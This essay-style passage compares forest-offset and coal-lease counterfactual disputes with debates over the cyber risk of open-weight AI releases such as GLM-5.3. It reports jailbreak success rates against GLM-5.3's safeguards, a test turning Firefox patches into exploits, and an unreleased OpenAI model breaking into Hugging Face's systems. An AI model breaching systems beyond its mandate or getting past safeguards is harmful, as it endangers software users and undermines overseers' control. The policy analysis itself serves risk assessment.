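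Satellites can measure actual forest loss fairly well, so the main uncertainty is in the forecast. Under Verra's older methods, the developer typically chose a reference region, measured recent deforestation there and projected it forward to set the project's baseline. A developer could choose a region where people were clearing forest faster than they would in the project area, and the baseline could stay in force for up to ten years.

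### Building a comparison forest

A synthetic control is a weighted average of several unprotected places, with weights that make it match the protected place before the project began. For a forest project, researchers build one in four steps:

1. They find unprotected forests that resemble the project's in ways that affect clearing, such as slope, tree cover and distance from roads.
2. They measure how much forest each place lost in each of several years before the project.
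3. A computer picks a weight for each unprotected forest. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, and the computer looks for the combination whose past losses best match the project's.
4. They keep those weights and calculate the same average for the years after the project began. This is the estimate of the counterfactual.

In the example, suppose there are two unprotected forests. Giving forest A a weight of two thirds and forest B a weight of one third reproduces the project's history exactly (all figures are hectares lost):

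| Year | Forest A | Forest B | Synthetic control | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years before | 100 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 years before | 150 | 450 | 250 | 250 |
| 1 year before | 200 | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| First year of project | 225 | 450 | 300 | 250 |

The project forest lost 50 hectares less than its synthetic control. To see whether that could be due to chance, researchers repeat the procedure for forests that never had a project. If gaps of 50 hectares often appear there too, the project's gap is not evidence that it worked.

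Unlike a forecast, a synthetic control doesn't require anyone to predict crop prices, elections or droughts, because forests A and B went through the same ones as the project forest. But it underestimates what the project prevented if a threat is specific to the project forest, like the road in the example. It also makes the project look better than it was if the project pushes loggers into forest A.

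### What the evaluations found

*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 12 projects using synthetic controls. Developers consistently assumed more deforestation in their baselines than the comparison forests later had. This was partly because deforestation across the Brazilian Amazon fell by about four fifths between 2004 and 2012, largely because of government policy. Developers who projected the earlier rate forward could claim credit for a fall that would have happened without them. They could do this honestly, since few people in 2004 expected the government to succeed.

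A second study, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), covered 26 project sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, Tanzania, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Most had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed. For 18 of the projects, the researchers could compare the results with the 89 million credits the developers had expected to generate by 2020. They estimated that only 5.4 million of those credits, or 6%, represented additional reductions. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset emissions.

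Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022) found what looks like a more favourable result in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*. They matched small squares of forest inside each of 40 projects in nine countries with similar squares outside. In the first five years, deforestation was 47% lower inside the projects than in the matched squares (95% confidence interval 24% to 68%). Degradation, which means damage that leaves some forest standing, was 58% lower.

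These results are compatible because a project can protect forest and still sell mostly worthless credits. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues also found that the reductions were small in absolute terms, because many of the projects were in places where people weren't clearing much forest. In the example, a project that cut losses by 47% compared with the synthetic control would lose 159 hectares instead of 300. It would save 141 hectares but get credits for 841, about six times as many, because the credits are measured against the forecast loss of 1,000.

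*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (*Science*, 2025), the most recent large re-estimate, applied synthetic controls to about fifty projects. Many had slowed deforestation somewhat, but only about a fifth had achieved the emission reductions they reported.

### The dispute over the comparison

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) criticized the second West study in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. They argued that its satellite data were unsuitable, that the synthetic controls were therefore unstable and poorly matched to the projects, and that calculation errors made a real reduction in deforestation even harder to detect. They also objected that a study of about two dozen projects had discredited more than a hundred. Edward Mitchard co-founded Space Intelligence, a company that maps forests for carbon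 projects, so he had a commercial interest as well as relevant expertise.

West and colleagues rejected the criticisms. Other studies are probably a better guide than this exchange. Satellite maps of the tropics contain errors, and errors that blur the difference between a project and its comparison forest make an effect harder to find. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues used a different map and method and found an effect, but the absolute reductions were still small. To justify the credits, the critics would have to show that comparison forests should have lost several times as much as they did. That seems unlikely for most projects, though it could well be true of a few that faced an unusual local threat.

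Verra objected to synthetic controls on similar grounds, arguing that they don't capture local conditions before a project starts, such as who is clearing the land and why. The objection fairly describes the method's main weakness. It is less convincing as a defence of the old baselines, because developers used their local knowledge to choose among several permitted forecasts and had a financial reason to choose a high one.

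### Verra's newer method

Verra replaced the old methods while defending the credits issued under them. Its new method, VM0048, came out in November 2023. Verra now obtains data on deforestation across a whole country or state over roughly the previous ten years and uses the average as the forecast. It then uses a map of deforestation risk to assign each project the share of that total that falls on its land.

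Suppose a state has lost an average of 20,000 hectares a year, and the risk map assigns 1.5% of the expected loss to the project in the example. The project's baseline is 300 hectares a year, regardless of what the developer predicts about the road. The shares for the whole state add up to 20,000 hectares, so developers can't collectively claim to have prevented more deforestation than Verra expected there. The old methods had no such limit, because each developer made a separate forecast.

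The new baseline is still a forecast. If a new government halves deforestation across the state, every project gets credit for the fall, as in Brazil after 2004. Verra reassesses baselines every six years, which limits the error but doesn't remove it. A synthetic control updated each year would account for national policy much better. But developers wouldn't know in advance how many credits to expect, which would make it harder to raise money for the patrols.

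### Warnings about an open-weight Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. It gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, because it expected other developers to reach the same level soon. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

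*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several blunter warnings from that week. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in nearly all software.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought such warnings were exaggerated. But his newsletter's April article, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, conceded that the cyber threat was more tangible than earlier worries about open models. It added that the threat depended largely on what Mythos could do and on the state of the software it would attack, neither of which outsiders knew.

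In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and CAISI, the US government centre that had also tested DeepSeek's models, put its cyber capabilities level with those of a closed model from February. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, predicted an underground economy in which people would rent out near-frontier open models to attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

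People who agree on a forecast of harm can still disagree about whether to allow a release. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicted that criminals with open models would cause billions of dollars in damage. It argued that this didn't justify restricting models in advance, though a possible takeover by superintelligent AI would.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first, then offered broader access and an API, and published the weights last, under the permissive MIT licence.

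Z.ai's own forecast had been wrong. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets towards a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The card's other scores give a mixed picture:

- The best earlier open-weight score on ExploitBench that the card lists is 32.2, by Moonshot's Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 was 22 points ahead of the open models.
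- The two best closed models scored 78.0 and 76.5, so it was about as far behind the closed frontier.
- On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and reproduce known flaws, it scored 84.5 and narrowly beat every model listed, open or closed.

Z.ai later described its approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written with Concordia AI, the safety organisation that evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The framework states that a release adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". By that standard, a low-risk claim for GLM-5.3 is not easy to defend, because no downloadable model came close to it on ExploitBench and the stronger closed models had safeguards.

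The framework uses GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing the right release channel, and a two-week delay did give defenders some time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter of the training company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary guardrails with the policy at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within days by warning about open models of this kind.

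### How dangerous the tests found it

What GLM-5.3's release can show about the April warnings depends partly on whether the model matched Mythos Preview. Lambert thought it had crossed that threshold "by all measures". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic, also found the two models similar. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a summary of the debate on a hosting company's blog, gives the main result, which is that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

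In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, is less sure of parity. Epoch AI combines many cyber tests into one index, on which GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CAISI's estimate of about four months, which Blanco cites, points to April. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been somewhat weaker than the model people had warned about.

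GLM-5.3's safeguards were weaker than Claude's. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. None of those techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think open models are dangerous, but CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing attacks. The GLM-5.3 tests measured whether the model would agree to help, not whether the resulting attack would have succeeded.

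Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on something closer to a real attack. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the fix appears in the public source code before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving the model a Firefox release and asking it to find such fixes and attack the flaws behind them. The model built a web page that could read files on any visitor's computer. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that this worked against all six Firefox releases current between 17 September and 26 October. The computing cost was about $1,000 per release.

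The result has limits. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, reports that an attempt on Google's Chrome failed even after Epoch had spent about $100,000. The Firefox attacks also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla closed on 27 October after Epoch reported it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. But after this test, it is hard to argue that GLM-5.3 does well only on benchmarks.

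Two other groups published results around the same time. Irregular, an AI security firm, ran 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result so far for an open model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute published its evaluation on 30 October, about two months after the weights were released.

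### A quiet September and a busy October

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert said the warnings were wrong, or at least on course to be. There was little public evidence that much had changed, and according to Blanco, nobody had by then publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert also argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump.

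A surge of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which someone on social media named "Black October". They included serious flaws in GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage code, and one known as PHP2Shell. Reports of hacks also increased, and emergency response teams were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert points out that the crypto industry isn't a good indicator because it has a long history of hacks.

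Lambert partly revised the claim on 30 October, largely standing by the earlier post but admitting to being "nervous about it". Lambert now thinks the post should have defined "fine", and that the word undersells what is coming for anyone who wasn't already expecting a turbulent period. Lambert expects an expensive change in how companies maintain software, but expects public infrastructure to keep running. Lambert also gives more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe.

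This was a reasonable response to new information, and few participants in the debate have examined their own forecasts so openly. It also shows how vague both sides' forecasts were. Lambert had called the opposing view falsifiable, but Wiblin didn't say how much damage counts as a disaster, and Anthropic's "could be severe" is compatible with any outcome. Readers could describe a month of emergency patching as either "chaos" or "more or less fine".

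### What September and October can show

A vulnerability disclosure means that someone found a flaw and reported it. That person is often a defender, and defenders were searching much harder than before. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai said in August that GLM-5.3 had found another 2,436 in 269 projects (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). It had disclosed only 53 of these and was keeping the other 2,383 private while developers prepared fixes (news.baeke.info, 2026). If many such embargoes ended in October, disclosures would have jumped even if no criminal had ever downloaded GLM-5.3.

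But the disclosures can cause attacks too. Epoch's test shows how cheaply an attacker can use a fix to attack users who haven't received it yet. The more flaws defenders fix, the more flaws attackers can find by reading the fixes quickly. An increase in attacks after October might therefore need both the defenders' searches and a cheap, unguarded model, so assigning all of it to either one would be arbitrary.

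According to Blanco, Lambert argues that public evidence links most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models, not open ones. This may be true, but misuse of closed models could also be easier to see. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse of their models, while Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can't trace an attack back to downloaded weights. GLM-5.3's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, and nobody knows what most of those copies are for. Even heavy misuse might produce very few attacks that anyone could attribute to the model.

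A rough calculation shows that the quiet September was only weak evidence that the release added little risk. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the release had added a lot of risk or only a little. The chance of no publicly attributed attack in the first month might be 95% if it had added a little, and still 80% if it had added a lot, because attackers need time to adopt a tool and investigators need time to identify its use. The quiet month then lowers the probability that the release added a lot of risk from 50% to about 46%.

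The October surge is also weak evidence. Suppose a surge in disclosures had a 90% chance under high added risk, and an 80% chance under low added risk because defenders were doing so much searching. The surge then raises the probability of high added risk again, to about 49%. These inputs are made up, and someone who thinks criminals adopt new tools within days should choose different ones. But anyone who treated either month as decisive was assuming that high and low added risk would produce very different public evidence.

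The timing is also a problem for Lambert's claim about April, because defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. If September was quiet because they had fixed the most dangerous flaws, that is evidence that the head start worked, and doesn't show that it was unnecessary. Those who gave the April warnings can't claim success either, since the flaws might have been less dangerous than they thought. Nobody tested an open release against the different defences in place in April.

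Forest researchers would try to solve these problems with a synthetic control. They could find comparison forests because a project protects one patch of land and leaves others alone. GLM-5.3 became available everywhere at once, and any company's software could be a target, so there is no unaffected group of companies to use for comparison in place of forest A or forest B.

If GLM-5.3 helps attackers mainly by turning fixes into attacks, then attacks should rise more on software whose users wait a long time for updates than on software that updates within hours. Suppose attacks on slow-updating products rise from 20 to 50 a month after the release, and attacks on fast-updating ones rise from 20 to 30. The 10 extra attacks on fast-updating products might reflect a general increase in crime or reporting. Subtracting those 10 from the 30 extra attacks on slow-updating products leaves 20 that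 may be related to the delay. This comparison removes causes that affect both groups equally, but it can't separate the effect of GLM-5.3 from that of closed models that are good at the same thing. Slow-updating products may also differ in other ways, such as having more small businesses among their customers.

### What to record before a release

The West studies were possible because developers had to put a number of hectares in a public document before anyone knew the outcome. A developer who says that a release adds little risk could do the same, and so could its critics. Z.ai's two-week delay would have been long enough to write such forecasts down. They would need to cover:

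- **The outcome.** A forecast needs a countable event with a date, such as at least three attacks within six months, each costing more than $100 million, in which the attacker used GLM-5.3 or a modified copy.
- **The judge.** An organisation chosen in advance decides whether an attack qualifies and how sure it must be about which model the attacker used. It should also report how many attacks it couldn't attribute to any model.
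- **Early signs.** Some effects should appear before major attacks do. One is the time between a published fix and the first attack on the flaw. Another is the number of underground services that rent out open models, which would test Saxe's prediction.
- **The backlog.** Defenders would report how many flaws they had found and not yet disclosed. Analysts could then tell how much of a later surge to expect from searches that had already taken place.
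- **The forecast without the release.** Each side says how many attacks it would expect if the developer kept the weights private, and which rival models it expects others to publish in the meantime.

Forecasters should give probabilities, because it is then possible to score them. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a critic gives the three-attack outcome a 60% chance and the developer gives it 10%:

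| | Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Developer | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

One result can't show who forecasts better, since an event with a 10% chance does sometimes happen. A record of 20 releases is more informative. If both sides repeat the same forecasts and the event follows three of the releases, the developer has the better average score, 0.13 to the critic's 0.33. If it follows 12, the critic has the better score, 0.24 to the developer's 0.49. Regulators would then have some reason to trust one side more about the next release, provided the later models aren't too different from the earlier ones.

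If a developer publishes a model's weights, only its forecast of attacks with the weights available can be scored, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without them. Carbon developers went wrong on the equivalent forecast, which was of deforestation without their projects. An AI developer with a good record of predicting total attacks could still be wrong about how many its own model caused. The written forecast would at least stop either side from changing its baseline afterwards, and it would show whether the two sides disagree about the total or only about what would have happened anyway.

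An experiment could answer the narrower question of how much a head start helps defenders. During a staged release, a developer could take several hundred software projects, choose half at random, and use the model to search those for flaws first. If attackers later break into the other half more often, the difference shows how much the head start helped. The estimate might be too high if attackers move on to the less protected projects. Making half the projects wait is also an ethical problem, though a developer with limited staff can't search every project at once. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn argued in September that the industry had about a year to find and fix its most dangerous flaws, and that delivering the fixes to users would be the hard part. Measuring what a few weeks' head start achieves would help developers decide how long to hold back the next set of weights.

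## Whether someone else would supply it, in forests, coal leases and rival models

What would happen without a release depends largely on what rivals offer. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private, some attackers would have given up and others would have used a different model. The share who would have switched successfully is a substitution rate, and coal regulators and participants in offset markets have argued about similar rates for decades. Claimants tend to assume a rate close to zero or close to 100%, whichever suits them, but most estimates fall in between.

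### Logging that moves elsewhere

Some leakage from forest projects is direct, as when a logging crew shut out of one forest moves to the next. The rest happens through the market. With less wood on sale, the price rises slightly and landowners elsewhere, perhaps in another country, cut more. Nobody can trace an extra tree felled far away to a particular project, so offset programmes usually deduct a standard percentage from a project's credits.

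California deducts 20% for its forest projects. Verra's rules for projects that substantially reduce harvests have used 20%, 40% or 70%, depending on what kind of forest is likely to supply the missing timber.

Published estimates are often much higher than California's figure. David Wear and Brian Murray (2004), in *Federal timber restrictions, interregional spillovers, and the impact on US softwood markets*, estimated that other producers in the United States and Canada replaced 84% of the timber lost when logging on federal land in the American West fell steeply. Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, got results from under 10% to over 90%, depending on region and type of project.

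If a project saves 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on its own land, California's 20% deduction leaves it with 80,000 credits. If the true leakage rate is 84%, the project saved only 16,000 tonnes overall and received five credits for each tonne. The 84% measures timber, though, and the carbon loss could be larger or smaller depending on where the replacement timber is cut. Harvesting a log from a fast-growing plantation adds less carbon dioxide to the atmosphere than harvesting one from an old forest.

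The timing of the deduction also matters. Barbara Haya (2019), in *The California Air Resources Board's U.S. Forest offset protocol underestimates leakage*, pointed out that a project can receive credits for reduced logging at the start, while CARB spreads the deduction for leakage over 100 years. If other landowners replace the timber within a few years, the extra emissions occur long before most of the deduction is made.

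### Coal that someone else would mine

Like an AI developer, a coal company that wants to open a mine gains from a high substitution rate, because it can then argue that blocking the mine would not reduce emissions. Its argument is therefore the closest parallel in climate policy to the claim that others will release an equivalent model anyway.

The US Bureau of Land Management (BLM) leases federally owned coal to mining companies. In 2010 it assessed four leases that would extend the lives of two mines in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, one by about four years and the other by about nine. The two mines produced 230 million tons a year, almost 20% of American coal. Burning that coal in power stations would emit about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of national emissions. BLM concluded that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference to emissions, because other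 mines would supply the same amount of coal.

Two environmental groups sued. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), Judge Briscoe, writing for the federal appeals court that covers Wyoming, called BLM's reasoning the "perfect substitution assumption" and rejected it on two grounds. BLM had no evidence for the assumption, because it had not examined how much coal other mines could produce, how quickly, or at what price. The assumption was also irrational, because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. BLM itself had written that the replacement coal would cost more, which would give power companies a reason to burn less coal and use more gas, nuclear or renewable energy.

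On appeal, the State of Wyoming defended the claim by arguing that the replacement coal would come from elsewhere in the same basin and cost no more. This was a better argument, but the court did not accept it because BLM had never made it. In its documents, BLM had pointed to mines outside the basin.

The environmental groups' victory was limited. The court ordered BLM to revise its analysis but left the leases in place, and companies were already mining three of the four. The court didn't estimate a substitution rate or require BLM to use an economic model. BLM could have approved the leases despite higher emissions, as long as it disclosed those emissions and gave rational reasons. Judge Baldock agreed with the other judges' economic analysis but thought they should not have commented on whether climate science was settled.

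E&E News' *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review* described the ruling as the first major one by a federal appeals court to address perfect substitution directly. The ruling is good authority for rejecting an unsupported claim of 100% substitution, but it doesn't show that the correct rate was low.

### Between none and all

Economists estimate the rate from how buyers and sellers respond to price. Suppose a government keeps some coal off the market. The price rises until two things together fill the gap: other mines sell more, and customers use less. The share that comes from other mines is the substitution rate:

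Substitution rate = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

Each response is the change in quantity, as a percentage of the market, when the price rises by 1%. If other mines then sell 1% more and customers use 0.3% less, then for every 1.3 tons taken off the market, other mines supply 1 ton and customers use 0.3 tons less. The replacement rate is 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%.

The 0.3 is a rough figure from a government report that BLM itself relied on. In one of the report's scenarios for 2030, coal cost 52% more than expected and Americans used 16% less of it. The report doesn't establish how strongly other mines would respond, so the table shows results for several values, each applied to the 382 million tons from the Wyoming leases.

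| Extra coal from other mines when the price rises 1% | Substitution rate | Carbon dioxide avoided each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 50% | 191 million tons |
| 1% | 77% | 88 million tons |
| 3% | 91% | 35 million tons |
| Unlimited | 100% | None |

BLM in effect chose the bottom row. Even at 91%, refusing the leases would have avoided 35 million tons a year. The true reduction would be smaller than the table shows, because some power stations would switch to gas, which also emits carbon dioxide. The formula is also only approximate for a cut as large as a fifth of national supply.

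Research on oil has produced a similar answer. In *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (2014), Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated that each extra barrel of Canadian oil brought to market by the proposed pipeline would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels and displace only 0.4 barrels from other producers. Their figure depends on the price responses they assumed, and oil and coal are different markets. But a supplier usually affects total consumption unless rivals can expand at no extra cost or customers would buy the same amount at any price.

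Open-weight models may come closer to that extreme than coal does. Once a developer has published a model, another million people can download it without anyone having to produce more, as a mine would. If an equivalent model is already public, supply is close to unlimited and the price barely changes when a developer withholds its own. But this does not apply to a model that a rival might publish next year, which, like a mine that nobody has yet approved, may never add to supply.

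### Rocky Hill and the "logical flaw"

Gloucester Resources wanted to open a mine at Rocky Hill in New South Wales, Australia, to produce coking coal for steelmaking. A state planning commission refused permission in 2017, and the company appealed. Its economist, Brian Fisher, argued that if Australia didn't supply the coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He argued that emissions might even rise, because those mines might operate to lower environmental standards.

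The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) refused permission again. Chief Judge Brian Preston found that another country would not necessarily open a mine to replace this one. India had introduced a coal tax and was expanding renewable energy, and developing countries might follow Australia's lead. The company had also given no evidence about prices or competing sources of coal.

Preston added that the argument had a "logical flaw". If a mine would cause unacceptable harm, that harm does not become acceptable because a hypothetical mine elsewhere might cause it too: "The environmental impact remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused." This point holds at any substitution rate, but it assumes the harm has already been judged unacceptable, so it can't help anyone decide how much harm is too much.

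The judgment is less convincing about what refusing the mine would achieve. Experts on both sides agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand for coking coal. Preston used this to show that mining would not move abroad and that steelmakers didn't need Rocky Hill. But if those other mines sold more coal because Rocky Hill never opened, they would be substitutes, and refusing permission would prevent less than the mine's full emissions. The court needed evidence of how much more they would sell, but had none.

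Preston refused the mine mainly because of its effects on the landscape, the community and local planning. He found that these were enough to refuse it and that its emissions were a further reason. The barrister Josie Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*, noted that the court was deciding for itself whether to approve the mine. In most leading climate cases, including *WildEarth Guardians*, judges only review whether an official made the decision lawfully. The reasoning has still had some influence. According to *Gloucester Resources case*, a page on an Australian environmental law site, a state commission used similar reasoning when it rejected the large Bylong coal project in September 2019.

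The two courts rejected different claims. BLM claimed, without evidence, that refusing the leases would make no difference. Gloucester Resources claimed that its mine was acceptable because someone else would cause the same harm. AI developers sometimes make both claims, but evidence that withholding a model would make no difference doesn't establish that releasing it is acceptable.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

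Several AI companies have written a version of the substitution argument into their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In October 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published a survey of these policies, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The survey counted thirteen organisations with a safety framework, at least six of which referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

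| Company | Policy in the survey | How other developers' models matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones |
| Anthropic | May 2025, since replaced | It might lower safeguards in a similar case, because its own added risk would be small |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may accept weaker security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
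| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It looks for help beyond existing public tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies described lowering safeguards in response to a rival's actions. Microsoft and Amazon instead use other tools as a baseline for judging what their own models add, much as Thinking Machines did for Inkling.

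OpenAI's clause comes from section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The company must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability (the framework's two danger levels) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards for that type of risk if it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
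- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These are real constraints, but the last one is weak when the rival's model is open-weight. Users can train away the model's refusals, so almost any filter on OpenAI's servers would be more protective than those refusals. If OpenAI judges that GLM-5.3 has High capability, it is the kind of release the clause describes.

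Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. Section 4.2 says that when an internal safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The section does not require a public announcement when that baseline affects the decision.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had just found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The posts on the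 company's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no replacement framework.

Anthropic's clause in the survey is no longer current. It came from version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic (2026) replaced with version 3.0 on 24 February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

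The new policy also requires regular risk reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says these are meant to disclose overall risk fully, including when a model poses absolute risk but adds little marginal risk. Such reports help guard against the substitution argument, because a company that reports absolute risk must disclose a danger even if a rival's model also poses it.

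Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy said that the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The September version dropped that sentence but still said that some measures have much less value to society if the rest of the industry doesn't use them.

Meta's test is the most forgiving if the company applies it literally. Suppose Meta and another company have equally capable models, and a terrorist could use either to carry out the same attack. The attack would still be possible without Meta's model, so Meta's model wouldn't count as critical. The other company could reach the same conclusion about its own model. Williams and colleagues caution that it's unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

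### When a rival's model is a real substitute

Suppose a company lowers its safeguards because a rival's equally capable model has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues say the risk of misuse would stay the same only if bad actors knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

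A professional criminal can use public test results to find which open model is best at hacking, but a lone amateur may only know the most famous chatbot. If a well-known company lowers its safeguards, the amateur gets help that was already available elsewhere but they might never have found. A release by a famous developer can also publicise a capability that an obscure model already had.

Switching from one downloaded model to another can be as simple as downloading a different file, but the two may need very different hardware. Someone who can run Inkling-Small may be unable to run Inkling. Switching from a chatbot to an open model is usually harder, as Williams and colleagues point out, because the user has to run the model or find someone who rents out access to it.

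Little direct evidence shows how attackers switch between models. If Lambert is right that most known AI-assisted attacks involved closed models, many attackers have stayed with guarded tools even though unguarded ones were free. They may not know about the alternatives, or may find them too weak or too much trouble. But attackers who did switch are harder to detect and may be missing from the record. Saxe predicted underground rental services, which would make switching much easier.

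Two models can be more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues cite research on this by Jones, Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt. An attacker can ask a strong model with safeguards to solve a difficult but innocent-looking part of a task, and give the openly harmful parts to a weaker model that has no safeguards. If the stronger model's developer removes that model's safeguards because the weaker one has none, the attacker no longer has to split the task.

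The list also assumes that the two models are equally capable, which is often untrue. Estimates in 2026 put the best open models roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An open model from last spring is a poor substitute for this autumn's best closed model on the hardest tasks, though it may be just as good at writing a phishing email. Open models can also differ widely from one another, as GLM-5.3's lead on ExploitBench showed.

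A company also has to find out what its rival's model can do and how well the model's safeguards work. This is hard for a closed model, since the rival may keep some of them secret. The competitor clauses are therefore easiest to verify when the rival has published its weights.

Misuse is only one kind of risk. Williams and colleagues argue that accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, increase with the number of people exposed. That number grows when someone new starts using an unsafe chatbot, but not when a user switches from one unsafe chatbot to another. For loss of control, substitution may not apply, because the first model's existence doesn't make the second one safer. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

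### Why a few percentage points matter

Suppose people do 100 units of harm with a newly released model. If 95% of that harm would have happened anyway with other models, the release added 5 units. If the true share is 60%, it added 40, or eight times as much.

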